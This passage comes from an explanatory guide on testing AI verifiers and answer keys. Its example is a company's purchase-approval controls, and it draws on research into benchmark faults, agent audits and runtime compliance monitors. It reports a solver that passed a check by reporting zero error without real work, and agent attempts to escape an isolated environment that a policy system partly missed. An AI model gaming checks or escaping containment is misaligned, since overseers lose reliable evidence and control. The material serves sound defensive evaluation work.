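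Changing the policy from strict to lenient altered 32% to 71% of the verdicts of four small judges, nearly always in the expected direction, so the judges were clearly using the policy. But rewrites with the same meaning also altered up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the variation between identical runs. Of the changed verdicts, 18% to 43% were on cases that human labellers had found clear. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no changes beyond that variation when given the equivalent rewrites. Weng and colleagues subtracted the variation between runs before attributing changes to the wording, so their result is easier to interpret than RAND's result on the essays.

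A verifier may also give the same verdict when a change to the rule should alter it. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave five models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, then deleted the relevant rule, replaced it with one from another area, or reversed its obligations by turning "must" into "must not". On average, the verdict changed in only 5% of cases after deletion, 8% after replacement and 7% after reversal. The four general-purpose models were 90% to 92% accurate with the original rule, and deleting it changed their accuracy by at most four percentage points.

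That does not prove that the models ignored the rules. Many cases could be judged from their content alone, and a model that knows what such rules usually require can reach the right verdict without the text. A better test uses a case whose verdict depends on the exact text. Suppose the testers give the verifier Dana's order with only Omar's approval and raise the limit in the control from 10,000 to 15,000. The order, which had a gap under the old limit, is now clean. A verifier that still flags it may be relying on what companies normally do, in which case it would give wrong verdicts whenever this company's rules were unusual.

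Tests should give the verifier the controls in the same arrangement as in real use. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that judges give different verdicts when they receive a full set of rules than when they receive the rules one at a time. If the company puts all 12 controls into one prompt, testing each control alone may miss false alarms that appear only when the verifier reads all 12 together.

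### When a false alarm points to the control

Some false alarms come from the way people write rules and record permissions. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent's provider sets money aside and pays the user if the agent breaks a promised rule. A fixed program decides whether the agent broke a rule by checking the record of its actions. When given the fullest records available, the program flagged 22 of the 298 runs labelled as having no violation, a false alarm rate of 7.4%. The researchers then examined all 22.

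Fifteen false alarms arose because the user had given permission in free text. In one, the user asked the agent to email hotel details to the user's wife and included her address in the message. The program checked recipients only against a structured list, did not find the address there and flagged the email. The study counts two of the 15 runs as false alarms even though the program also caught real mistakes in them, including a payment to the placeholder account "UNKNOWN_IBAN".

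The company would have the same problem with Priya's email. It could give the verifier access to emails, or it could require every approval to be in the log, which is closer to what Hua and colleagues recommend. If it chose the log, the control would have to state that requirement, and the email variant would become a planted gap.

The other seven false alarms came from ambiguous rules. One rule required agents to read a document before sharing it outside the company. The program flagged an agent that shared a file with an outside colleague without opening it, although the user had named the file and asked the agent to share it. Another rule required agents to change strategy after more than three identical requests. It was meant to stop agents stuck in a loop, but the program counted every repeated request, including those of an agent that reread a document several times while editing it.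 The human annotators labelled that case a violation, but the three language models that labelled the runs did not.

When people who understand a rule disagree about a case, changing the verifier won't resolve their disagreement. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures a rule's ambiguity by how much people would disagree about whether particular actions comply with it. It also uses a language model to write short scenarios that comply with one version of a rule and violate another. Both ideas are useful for checking a control.

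Suppose an order for 15 monitors at 640 each has one approval. The total is 9,600 before tax and 11,520 with tax at 20%. The control requires two approvals for "amounts above 10,000" but does not specify whether the amount includes tax. If the verifier flags this order and the answer key marks it as compliant, the result counts as a false alarm, even though the control's wording allows either reading.

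The testers can show the order and the control to several people who approve purchases and ask each person separately whether the order complies, without revealing the verifier's verdict. If everyone says yes, the verifier is probably wrong. If everyone says no, the answer key needs correcting. If they disagree, the company should rewrite the control, and the testers should leave the case out of the false alarm rate until then.

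Developers can easily mistake a defect in the verifier for an error in the work it checks. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a test of agents that rebuild old software from its specification, found 28 defects in its own verifiers. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the team had first blamed the model whose work they were checking. They now investigate the test itself whenever several separately written solutions agree with each other but not with the expected answer. The company could likewise investigate its verifier when several experienced buyers handle an order in the same way and the verifier flags them all.

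Suppose the company decides that the limit applies before tax and adds this to the control. The order for 15 monitors is now clean, so the testers can return it to the suite as a valid variant. They can add a twin for 16 monitors, which costs 10,240 before tax and has a gap if only one person approves it. A verifier that reads the new wording should pass the first order and flag the second.

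## How do you know that the answer key is right?

The answer key records the correct verdict for each case, such as a pass for the 15-monitor order and a flag for the 16-monitor order. Every rate in the test depends on this key, and the people and programs that write it make mistakes.

### What a few wrong labels do to the results

Suppose the suite has 1,000 orders labelled clean, but 30 of them contain a gap that nobody noticed. The verifier wrongly flags 2% of clean orders and detects 90% of gaps, so it will flag about 19 of the 970 clean orders and 27 of the 30 with gaps. The testers count all 46 flags as false alarms, although 27 are correct, and report a false alarm rate of 4.6%, more than twice the true rate.

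The general formula is:

Measured false alarm rate = *f* + *e* × (*d* − *f*)

Here *f* is the true false alarm rate, *e* is the share of "clean" cases that contain a gap, and *d* is the verifier's detection rate on those cases. In the example, 2% + 3% × 88% = 4.6%.

The opposite mistake lowers the measured detection rate. If 3% of the cases labelled as gaps are actually clean, the rate falls from 90% to 87.4%. The shift is 2.6 percentage points in both examples, but it matters much more to a rate of 2% than to one of 90%.

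Wrong labels can also make a worse verifier look better. If a verifier had the same actual false alarm rate but detected only half the gaps, its measured false alarm rate would be 3.4%, so a company that compared only false alarm rates would prefer it.

If the verifier misses all 30 unnoticed gaps, the measured false alarm rate is 1.9%, and the 30 misses are counted as correct passes. This could easily happen, because gaps that people overlooked are probably harder to see than most. Testers won't find these misses if they recheck only the cases where the verifier and the answer key disagree. They should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agree, using reviewers who can't see either verdict.

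### Six checks on the cases and the key

Yin and colleagues took the tasks for VerifierBench from existing benchmarks, each of which came with its own verifier. They labelled every test case from the task's requirements, then put the cases and the existing verifiers through six checks. The company could do the same with a short rule program that checks its simpler controls.

| Check | What the testers do | What it could expose in the purchase suite |
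|---|---|---|
| Replay | Run the existing verifier on every case and compare its verdicts with the labels | An edit that should have removed Priya's approval but left a copy in the log |
| Repeatability | Run it again on the same case from the same starting state | A supplier check that depends on how fast the register loads |
| Provenance | Link each verdict to the exact case file and verifier version | A label that predates a change to the order total |
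| Consistent labels | Look for identical inputs with opposite labels | Twins that differ only on a page the verifier never receives |
| Trivial baselines | Try verifiers that pass everything, flag everything or pass only the reference solution | A suite without planted gaps, clean cases or valid variants |
| Mutation testing | Remove or weaken one check in the verifier and run the suite again | A control that no case tests |

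When replay produced a disagreement, Yin and colleagues went back to the task's requirements, since either the label or the verifier could be wrong.

Mutation testing reveals gaps in the suite. If the testers delete "the price matches the quote" from the rule program and every verdict stays the same, no case in the suite depends on that control, and a verifier that ignored prices would score the same as one that checked them. Yin and colleagues made 1,410 such changes, between two and 11 per task, and the cases they kept exposed all of them. They counted a change as exposed only if both versions of the verifier returned usable verdicts that differed, so a crash didn't count.

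One check can hide the removal of another. If an order lacks both an approval and a quote, the program will still flag it for the missing quote after the testers delete the approval check. In 87 comparisons, Yin and colleagues made a second change to both versions to remove this interference. The company can mostly avoid the problem by planting one gap at a time.

The method works less well on a language model. When testers delete a control from the model's instructions, its verdicts may hardly change, as Sadhu and colleagues found. The testers then can't tell whether the suite lacks a case that tests the control or the model didn't need the deleted text.

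### Skipped tests that counted as passes

The six checks led Yin and colleagues to exclude 45 of their 267 original tasks, about one in six, because of faults in the source material:

- In 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.
- Five tasks had answer keys that contradicted the rules on default settings.
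- Three software-repair tasks had faults in how a program read the results. One fault gave full marks to an empty report, so a repair that changed nothing could pass.
- One task treated a browser that failed to start as a successful security check.
- One task gave opposite verdicts on the same case in repeated runs.

The skipped tests are the easiest of these faults to reproduce by accident. A purchase checker might skip the supplier control because the register is unavailable, find no violation and record a pass, so the order appears to meet a control that nobody checked.

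All 4,993 labels on the remaining 222 tasks matched the existing verifiers' verdicts. Yin and colleagues warn that this agreement doesn't prove every label correct, because the label and the verifier can contain the same error.

### Confirm a suspected fault by running it

A reviewer who reads a verifier's code will suspect more faults than the code has. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a fault as confirmed only after running a counterexample, such as a wrong solution that the verifier accepts.

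Researchers used a language model to audit the checking programs for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents. The auditor reported 723 suspected faults, and 715 of the reports cited code that existed. A second model then tried to refute each report and rejected it if there was any doubt, which left 158. The researchers could test 70 of these by running an example. They confirmed 36, refuted two and got no result from one. The other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' set-up.

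The 36 confirmed faults affected 27 of the 82 tasks. This is a minimum, since the researchers never ran examples for 88 of the suspected faults that survived review. If all 88 are real too, 62 tasks have at least one fault. One checking program compared five totals but did not check which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". A purchase checker that compared only the number of approvals with the number of orders would have the same weakness.

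Zhang and colleagues also tested the auditor on two verifiers, one written to be correct and one with a planted fault. The auditor reported no faults in the first and found the planted fault in the second. Two verifiers are too few to estimate the auditor's error rate, but the test would have exposed an auditor that reported faults in every verifier.

The same project shows that a verifier's apparent miss may be a fault in the test case. The researchers made 279 altered versions of reference solutions by cutting scripts short, changing numbers or deleting records. The official tests accepted 90 of them. In 33 of these, the cut left the result the same as the reference solution's. The researchers examined the other 57 by hand and found that 42 still met every requirement. Only the remaining 15 revealed a real fault in the tests. If the researchers had labelled every altered solution as wrong,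 75 of the 90 apparent misses would have been errors in the answer key.

They also audited a model judge that marks answers for all 500 tasks in a benchmark called MCP-Atlas. The judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks when given identical input twice, with its randomness setting at zero. Its instructions allowed numbers to be up to 5% off, but on 100 tasks it rejected answers that were 4% off, and on 40 it accepted answers that were 6% off. A single verdict from a model like this is a poor basis for an answer key. Testers can check for misapplied limits with cases on either side of each limit, such as orders for 10,000 and 10,001.

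### Reference answers need their own test

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 28 verifier defects, including some that could not be found by comparing results with the reference answers. The researchers had produced some of those answers with their own reference program, then tested the verifier by running the same program through it. The program's output always matched the answers it had produced, even when they were wrong. In one industrial-control task, the reference program followed a timing rule that contradicted the specification's worked example. The researchers noticed only when three models produced identical logs that were one cycle ahead of the reference.

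Their remedy is to work out some answers by hand from the specification and store them with the test. At the company, someone could take ten orders, read the controls and write down the verdicts before running the rule program. If the testers copy the verdicts from the program's output, the test only shows that the program still gives the same verdicts, not that the verdicts are correct.

Even when a reference answer is correct, its pass mark may be impossible to reach. The researchers solved each task by the method its specification prescribed and measured the remaining error. Four tolerances were too tight for the prescribed method to meet. They also deleted one case because they couldn't show that its pass mark was reachable.

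A reference answer may be right even when several independent solutions contradict it. In one task, four solutions agreed on a figure that differed from the reference answer. The reference program repaired a self-crossing shape before measuring its area, while the grading program measured the unrepaired shape. The researchers advise checking that both programs calculate the same quantity before changing the reference answer.

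The most serious defect was in a fluid-flow task, where the verifier accepted the error value that the solution reported. A 134-line program could get full marks by copying formulas from the specification and reporting an error of zero, even though it had no grid, which a real solver would need. The researchers withdrew an earlier claim that passing this task showed real ability to solve such problems. Likewise, a purchase verifier should count the approvals in the log, even if the form has a field with "approvals: 2".

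### Faults in the software that runs the tests

A fault in the harness, the software that runs the tests and records their results, can spoil a correct key. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had one AI agent build small software services from a specification and other agents write tests for them. They treated a test as invalid if it failed on a reference version of the service, and at first counted 323 invalid tests.

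The harness had caused 282 of those failures. Some agents had written tests that run several times with different input values, but the harness called every test without values. These tests crashed on every program, correct or not, and the harness recorded each crash as a failure. As a result, 7% to 11% of the agents' tests appeared to be invalid, depending on the set-up, when the true figure was between 0.7% and 2.3%.

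In this study, a program could be released only if it passed every test. All the final programs were correct, but the set-up with the most thorough testing blocked 14 out of 15. After Sion and April repaired the harness and ran the affected tests, that set-up still blocked eight.

The records already showed that one of the building agents had refused to change its program, explaining that the test functions were receiving no arguments. Sion and April conclude that a harness should reject a test it can't run instead of reporting a failure. In Terminal-Bench, a test that didn't run had instead counted as a pass. The company's harness could record "did not run" as a separate result. Before each test session, the testers could also send it one clean order, one order with an obvious gap and one unreadable file, and check that it records three different results.

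### When the key and the verifier share a blind spot

A gap that both the key's author and the verifier miss leaves no trace in the results. Suppose each misses 10% of gaps. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss 1%, or ten gaps in 1,000. If they always make the same mistakes, they both miss 100. When each has the same miss rate *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

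*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this formula to the nine model judges whose combined votes were worth about two independent votes. They calculate a correlation of about 0.44, which gives 49 shared misses in 1,000. The judges came from seven model families, so choosing different families doesn't make their mistakes independent. But those judges were rating generated text, and the figure could be different for an answer key.

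People share blind spots too. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. If a control is misleading, a human tester and a model may both misread it.

Sion and April tested two kinds of separation, using 46 planted faults. In the first comparison, a new agent on the same model wrote its own tests without access to the builder's conversation. Across five runs, these tests detected 95% of the faults, compared with 85% for the builder's tests. The new agent could also improve its tests through mutation testing, which may explain part of the difference. But even a version of the new agent that saw the specification and not the program detected 91%.

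In the second comparison, the new agent ran on a model from another company and detected only 85%. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5, so they can't separate the effect of changing vendors from a difference in the models' ability. The result does show that using a different vendor's model doesn't guarantee better tests. If a program or a person can check a control reliably, it is safer to have that program or person write the key.

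### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a protocol for audits of AI agents that grades independence from 0 to 3 in three respects.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor and the audited system share? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited agent or its operators | Model version, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
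| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited one pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, before it commits the record |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor | No learned components, and separate access to the data | Only someone who breaks the hardware protection |

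The lowest of the three grades is the overall grade. If either side won't disclose which models and tools it uses, the middle column can't score above 1. The protocol has seven steps:

1. List the agents, their tools, their access rights and the systems they act on.
2. Record who deploys, pays, hosts and instructs each party.
3. Record the models, tools and settings that each party actually runs.
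4. Grade every record that the opinion relies on, and state what it covers and leaves out.
5. Test the audited agent against known threats, using a system that doesn't share all its components.
6. Have a named person give the opinion, with the authority to withhold it.
7. Publish the opinion with all three grades, the share of records whose coverage is known and, where somebody has measured them, the auditor's detection and false alarm rates.

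The worked case is close to the purchase example. An agent matches purchase orders with invoices and delivery records. An internal audit team checks it with a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. This audit scores 1, 0 and 1, so its overall grade is 0.

Ghanem and Al-Bander reasoned about which faults each arrangement could detect, but they didn't audit a real agent. They calculate that the internal audit would catch and report 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, counting only the two kinds of fault it could detect. That figure depends on values they chose, and it ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary those values. Whatever the values, an auditor who relies on a log can't detect a change if the operator can rewrite that log without leaving a trace.

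The overall grade can also mislead, so it makes sense to read all three grades. In the same model, an internal team with different technology and well-protected records gets an overall 1 but detects more in the worst case than an audit with a 2 in every column. The company could use the table for its answer key, although Ghanem and Al-Bander designed it for audits. If testers generate the labels with the verifier's own model and set-up, the key scores 0 in the middle column, no matter who employs the testers.

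### When experts disagree about the right verdict

Some controls leave a point open, as the one about amounts above 10,000 did on tax. Most of the truly invalid tests in Sion and April's study required behaviour that the specification didn't settle, such as accepting passwords with characters that the software can't encode. An answer key can have the same flaw if whoever wrote it chose one reading of a control without telling anyone.

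Sion and April also deliberately left five points open in one specification. When agents running on the same model as the builder wrote tests from the specification before seeing the program, they raised two of these points in most runs. The builder never raised either point, nor did the agent running on the other company's model. The company could similarly ask someone who hasn't seen the verifier to list the open questions in each control before anyone labels the cases.

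One example is the control "one need goes into one order". Dana orders ten monitors for a new team in March and eight more in April, when the team grows. The orders cost 6,400 and 5,120, and each has one approval. A single order for the total, 11,520, would need two approvals. Three experienced buyers say that these are two separate needs, while two others say that Dana has split one order.

The testers should record all five verdicts with the reasons, because recording only "clean" would hide the disagreement. The reasons may also show that somebody overlooked a document, and the buyers can then look again and perhaps agree. If they still disagree, the company can rewrite the control, for example to say that orders for the same team from the same supplier within 30 days count as one.

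Until then, the testers can leave the disputed orders out or score the verifier under each reading. Suppose the suite has 190 undisputed clean cases, 50 undisputed gaps and ten disputed orders like Dana's. The verifier flags four of the clean cases, 45 of the gaps and eight of the disputed orders.

| Reading | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The disputed orders are clean | 45 of 50 (90%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
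| The disputed orders have gaps | 53 of 60 (88%) | 4 of 190 (2.1%) |

If the company would accept a false alarm rate of 6%, it can go ahead while it settles the wording of the control. If its limit is 3%, the decision depends on what the control means, which more testing can't determine.

Once the testers correct the key, they need to update the old results. In the study of the 28 verifier defects, the researchers rescored existing work if the specification had stayed the same, and ran the task again if they had added information to the specification. By the same rule, if only a label was wrong, the testers can compare the saved verdicts with the corrected key. If the company has rewritten the control, they have to run the verifier again, because its earlier verdicts were based on the old wording.

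## Which controls and conditions should the test suite cover?

The orders for 15 and 16 monitors both test the control on amounts above 10,000, and both have complete paperwork. A suite could contain hundreds of such orders, all correctly labelled, without testing how the verifier treats a supplier who isn't on the approved list. The testers need a plan that lists what each control requires, how a decision can fail it, and what might make the failure harder to spot.

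### Split each control into statements

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an official model for this, Special Publication 800-53A, which sets out procedures for verifying that security and privacy controls are in place and achieve what they should (NIST, 2022). *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts those procedures for organisations outside the federal government that hold sensitive government data. It splits each requirement into "determination statements", which an assessor can judge one at a time.

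Their requirement on separation of duties has two statements: that the organisation has identified which duties need separating, and that it has defined access rights to support the separation. Account management has 28 statements. Six of these are only about whether the organisation has set a value or condition, such as how long an account may stay unused before someone disables it. Until the organisation sets that time limit, nobody can judge whether staff disable accounts in time. The purchasing company had the same problem when its control didn't specify whether the 10,000 limit included tax.

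The control "amounts above 10,000 need two approvals" might split like this:

| Statement | A gap that fails it |
|---|---|
| Two approvals are on file | The log has only Omar's approval |
| The approvals come from different people | Omar approves twice |
| Both people may approve this amount | Priya may approve only up to 5,000 |
| Both approved before the order went out | Priya approves two days later |
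| Both approved the final version | Dana adds four monitors after Omar approves |

The last three statements go beyond the control's wording, so the testers should ask the company whether they apply and add them to the control if they do. Each statement also needs a label that links it to its control, as in Ross and Pillitteri's procedures, so that testers can trace a failed test to that control.

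Ross and Pillitteri's assessors record each statement as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and the second finding can also mean that they couldn't get enough information. For a verifier test, the testers should change this part of the model and record missing information separately.

### List the ways each statement can fail

A statement can fail in several ways, and a verifier may catch only some of them. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists these failures for the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for providers of high-risk AI systems. The list has 20 types of gap in four areas. The five logging gaps include logs that leave out required events, logs that the provider deletes before the six-month minimum, and logs that staff keep by hand.

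The researchers then tested a system that finds these gaps in companies' answers to compliance questionnaires. It scored 0.83 out of 1 for finding and correctly naming them. But the 41 answers in the test contained only 37 gaps, which belonged to 15 of the 20 types. The score therefore doesn't measure performance on the other five types, and it rests on an average of only about 2.5 examples for each of the 15 types that appeared.

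A coverage matrix makes such omissions easy to see. It has a row for each statement or type of gap, a column for each condition, and the number of test cases in each cell. A row of zeros means the suite never tests that statement or gap, even if it has many cases overall.

### Start with one gap and one clean case per control

The smallest useful suite has one faulty case and one clean case for every control. Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Don't Trust*, used this design at Meta to test EvoPilot, a system that checks whether experiments on video search compare like with like. Its ten rules include one requiring both sides of a comparison to use data from the same dates. For each rule, the researchers prepared a clean fixture (a small fixed test input) and a copy with one faulty field. EvoPilot accepted all ten clean fixtures and blocked all ten faulty ones.

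One fault came from a real mistake in an experiment. Both sides were set to return 600 videos, but one returned 3,000. An earlier AI agent had missed this and blamed a new model component for a 22-point fall in the results. When researchers fixed the comparison and reran it, the component improved the results.

For the purchase verifier, this design needs 24 cases, few enough to run after every change. They would reveal a control that the verifier completely ignores or always flags, but not how often it makes less obvious mistakes. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their ten pairs don't establish how many faults EvoPilot would catch in real use or how often it would block sound work. Each check was also tested on the kind of fault it was built to catch, so a perfect score was likely.

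Software-security testers have long combined flawed and sound examples. The Juliet suite, which NIST distributes, and the OWASP Benchmark, from a software-security non-profit, both do this to test tools that search code for weaknesses. Juliet repeats the same flaw in simple and more complicated code, which shows whether a tool can still find it when the surrounding code changes. The purchase suite needs similar variations.

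### Add conditions that make the verdict harder

The test suite should include both small and large violations of a control. For example, an order for 10,240 with one approval is just over the limit for a single approval, while one for 60,000 is far over it. Some controls have no numerical limit, so testers need another scale, such as how obvious the violation is. If Dana approves her own request, the log might show her full name, her initials or a shared department account that another document links to her.

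**Evidence.** The documents may be complete, scattered, missing or in conflict. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) shows that the same problem with evidence can affect one control badly and another not at all. The researchers built a monitor that checks AI agents against four data-protection rules and blocks any action that breaks one. It relies partly on labels that identify the personal data in each message, such as an address or a date of birth. When they removed half of these labels at random, the monitor missed 60% of the cases at a simulated bank in which an agent disclosed a customer's details after an erasure request. It still caught every case in which an agent used data for an undeclared purpose, because that rule doesn't use the labels. Testing poor evidence with only one control could therefore give a misleading result for the rest.

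**Exceptions.** Suppose the company lets a single manager approve an urgent repair above 10,000. The suite needs a clean case, where the repair is a real emergency, and a case with a gap, where someone has marked an ordinary order "urgent". Without the second case, a verifier that accepts any order marked "urgent" would look correct.

**Interacting controls.** Two orders may split a single need, as some buyers said Dana's orders for 6,400 and 5,120 did. A verifier that checks each order separately can apply the approval control correctly to both and still miss the split.

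One control can also catch violations that another was meant to catch. Kahani and colleagues disabled each of their four rules in turn, in four simulated services. In three of the 16 tests, no additional violations got through because the other rules blocked them. In the simulated shop, for example, the monitor still caught every use of data for an undeclared purpose after the researchers disabled the rule against it. This is another reason to plant one gap at a time and record which control the verifier cited.

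### Count real gaps and include suspicious clean cases

Kahani and colleagues chose one kind of violation for each rule. For the consent rule, a user falsely claims to have already agreed to marketing, and the agent breaks the rule if it then sends a marketing email. In each simulated service, they ran 100 dialogues for each kind of violation, half with requests reworded by a language model and half with prompts from published collections of attacks. They added 50 ordinary harmless dialogues and 50 that were harmless but looked suspicious, such as a customer volunteering a home address.

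Clean dialogues that looked suspicious revealed false alarms that did not show up in tests with ordinary ones. In the medical service, a simple filter that blocks certain categories of sensitive data flagged none of the 50 ordinary dialogues but 56% of the suspicious-looking ones. For the purchase verifier, similar clean cases might include a large order from a new but approved supplier, or two orders from Dana in one week for different needs.

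Only 1,033 of the study's 1,600 dialogues designed to cause a violation did so. The dialogues were divided into 32 groups of 50, one for each combination of service, rule and style of attack, and three groups contained no violations. A monitor that did nothing would have appeared to stop every violation in those three groups. A coverage matrix should therefore count only the gaps actually present in the cases.

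### Cover 288 combinations with 48 cases

Combining every control with every condition quickly produces a large suite. Suppose the company tests its 12 controls with three sizes of gap and these four kinds of evidence:

- **Complete:** one document settles the question.
- **Scattered:** the verifier has to combine several documents.
- **Partial:** a document is missing, but another settles the question.
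- **Conflicting:** two documents disagree, and the policy states which one counts.

Each case either has a gap or is clean. Each clean case matches a case with a gap of a given size, but with the gap removed, such as an order for 10,240 with both approvals. Including both versions gives 12 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 288 combinations. The suite also needs separate cases where the evidence doesn't settle the verdict and the right answer is "missing information".

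Testers can start with fewer cases because most software failures depend on only a few conditions at once. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two conditions caused most of the failures studied, and that six or fewer caused nearly all of them. Testers can therefore use a covering array, a set of cases in which every combination of a chosen number of settings appears at least once. To cover every pair of settings, for example, the suite needs a supplier case with conflicting evidence and a supplier case of the large size, but a single case with all three settings covers both pairs.

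The company needs at least 48 cases, because there are 12 × 4 pairs of control and evidence. With careful planning, 48 are also enough. Here are three of the 12 rows:

| Control | Complete | Scattered | Partial | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two approvals | Small gap | Medium, clean | Large gap | Small, clean |
| Price matches quote | Medium, clean | Large gap | Small, clean | Medium gap |
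| Approved supplier | Large gap | Small, clean | Medium gap | Large, clean |

Every control appears with all four kinds of evidence, with all three sizes, and in cases both with and without gaps. If the other nine rows follow the same rotation, the 48 cases cover every pair.

The 48 cases don't cover every group of three settings. For example, the two-approvals control has a clean case with conflicting evidence, but no gap with conflicting evidence. Suppose the request form lists two approvals and the log, which takes precedence under the policy, has only one. A verifier that relies on the form would miss this gap, and none of the cases would reveal the error. The price control does have a gap with conflicting evidence, but the verifier may handle that one correctly.

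There are 336 groups of three settings, and the 48 cases leave half of them untested. Adding the missing twin for each case doubles the suite to 96 cases and reduces the number of untested groups from 168 to 96:

| Settings combined | Possible combinations | Untested with 48 cases | Untested with 96 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, evidence, size | 144 | 96 | 96 |
| Control, evidence, gap or clean | 96 | 48 | 0 |
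| Control, size, gap or clean | 72 | 24 | 0 |
| Evidence, size, gap or clean | 24 | 0 | 0 |

A different set of 144 cases could cover all 336, but it would lack many of the twins. The 96-case version is probably the better place to start, because it tests whether the verifier can tell a gap from a clean case for every control and every kind of evidence, though not at every size.

NIST warns that testing pairs is not enough, because many failures occur only when three or more conditions combine. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single value caused about 40% of one web server's failures and a combination of two caused another 30%. Together, combinations of up to three values accounted for almost 90%. Testing every pair could have missed about 30% of the failures. NIST also cites several studies in which testing every combination of four to six settings found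 all the faults that exhaustive testing found. The purchase example has only four settings, so testing every combination of four would mean running all 288 cases.

These figures come from ordinary software, which usually gives the same result each time. A language model may not, so one correct verdict doesn't rule out a fault. Its mistakes may also depend on details the testers didn't include as settings, such as the length of an email. Testers can use NIST's method to choose which combinations to try, but not to work out which settings matter.

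### Decide which controls get more cases

A covering array gives each control about the same number of cases. That is a reasonable start when the company knows little about its verifier, but controls differ in how often people break them and how serious a missed gap would be. ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?* reproduces NIST's guidance that organisations should use their risk assessments to decide how extensive and rigorous each assessment should be.

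Suppose the company has 60 more gap cases to divide among three controls. The invented figures below show how much the choice of method matters.

| | Business reason | Two approvals | Approved supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps a year | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Loss from each missed gap | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Verifier's known misses | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Cases, if equal | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cases, by frequency | 40 | 16 | 4 |
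| Cases, by harm | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Cases, by past misses | 48 | 12 | 0 |

Allocating cases by frequency makes the suite resemble daily work, but it gives only four cases to the supplier control, where each missed gap causes the largest loss. The harm row multiplies the number of gaps by the loss from each, which reverses the order of the controls. However, the company may have to guess the losses, especially for gaps that have never caused harm.

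Past misses show where this verifier has failed, but the zero recorded for the supplier control could mean either that the verifier caught every gap or that nobody checked suppliers after the orders went out. If the company allocates test cases by past misses alone, that control will get none, and the company won't learn which explanation is right.

A sensible compromise is to give every control a minimum number of cases, allocate most of the rest according to harm, and add a case for every known miss. The minimum depends on how precisely the company wants to measure the verifier's performance on each control. Clean cases need a separate allocation, because a control that people rarely break can still cause many false alarms.

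### An average can hide a control that doesn't work

Suppose each of the 12 controls has ten gap cases. The verifier catches every gap in 11 controls and none in the twelfth, the supplier control, perhaps because it can't open the supplier register. Its overall detection rate is 110 out of 120, or 92%. If the testers had allocated the 120 cases by frequency and given the supplier control only two, the rate would be 98%, although the verifier would still miss every supplier gap.

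*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has a milder version of this problem in its results. It tests a system that decides whether a company's AI agents may carry out each action they propose. The system blocked, restricted or sent for approval 94.8% of 842 actions that broke a policy, but only 34 of the 43 attempts (79.1%) to escape an isolated environment or reach a forbidden network. These attempts made up only 5% of the total, so the overall rate would still have been 90.7% if the system had let all 43 through.

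The company should therefore report results for each control and decide in advance the worst result it will accept on any of them. Totaling the matrix's columns also helps, because a verifier could do well on every control when documents are complete and fail whenever they conflict. A poor result in a cell with few cases is only a reason to look closer. If the verifier misses one gap out of two, the testers need more cases of that kind before they can estimate how often it misses them.

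### Update the matrix when the verifier fails

Tripathi and colleagues propose adding every failed case to a regression suite, a set of past cases that testers rerun after each change. For example, if an agent opens a document it has no right to see, the company tightens the access rule and repeats the same request to check that the change worked. The proposal is sensible, but the paper reports no measurements of how well it works.

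A test case can become too easy when it is reused. If developers adjust the verifier's instructions until it catches one split order for monitors, it may still miss one for chairs. Testers can keep the original case to check that the old fault hasn't returned, and add new versions with different items, amounts and wording. They should hide some of the new versions from the developers.

Filling every cell of the matrix doesn't prove that the verifier works. Tripathi and colleagues calculate coverage as the share of listed threats and requirements that have at least one control, even if that control only records what happened and blocks nothing. They state that "Coverage is not proof of security". Test coverage has the same limit, because a cell with one case counts as covered even if the verifier got that case wrong.

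The list may also be incomplete. Suppose someone changes a supplier's bank details just before payment, and the money goes to a fraudster. If none of the 12 controls mentions bank details, the verifier could pass every test and still approve the payment. The testers can look for omissions by comparing the matrix with audit findings and complaints, and by asking buyers about problems they have seen that match no row. If a problem breaks an existing control in a new way, the testers add a row for it. The bank fraud breaks no existing control, so the company would first have to write a new one.

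## How many cases and how many repeated runs are needed?

The 96-case suite has only four gap cases for each control. For example, a verifier that misses half of all orders from unapproved suppliers would still catch all four in the suite about 6% of the time, so a perfect score on four cases is weak evidence that the verifier is reliable.

The verifier may also flag an order in one run and pass it in the next. Repeated runs show how much its verdicts on those four orders vary, but the testers need more cases to learn how it would handle other orders.

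### What a perfect score can hide

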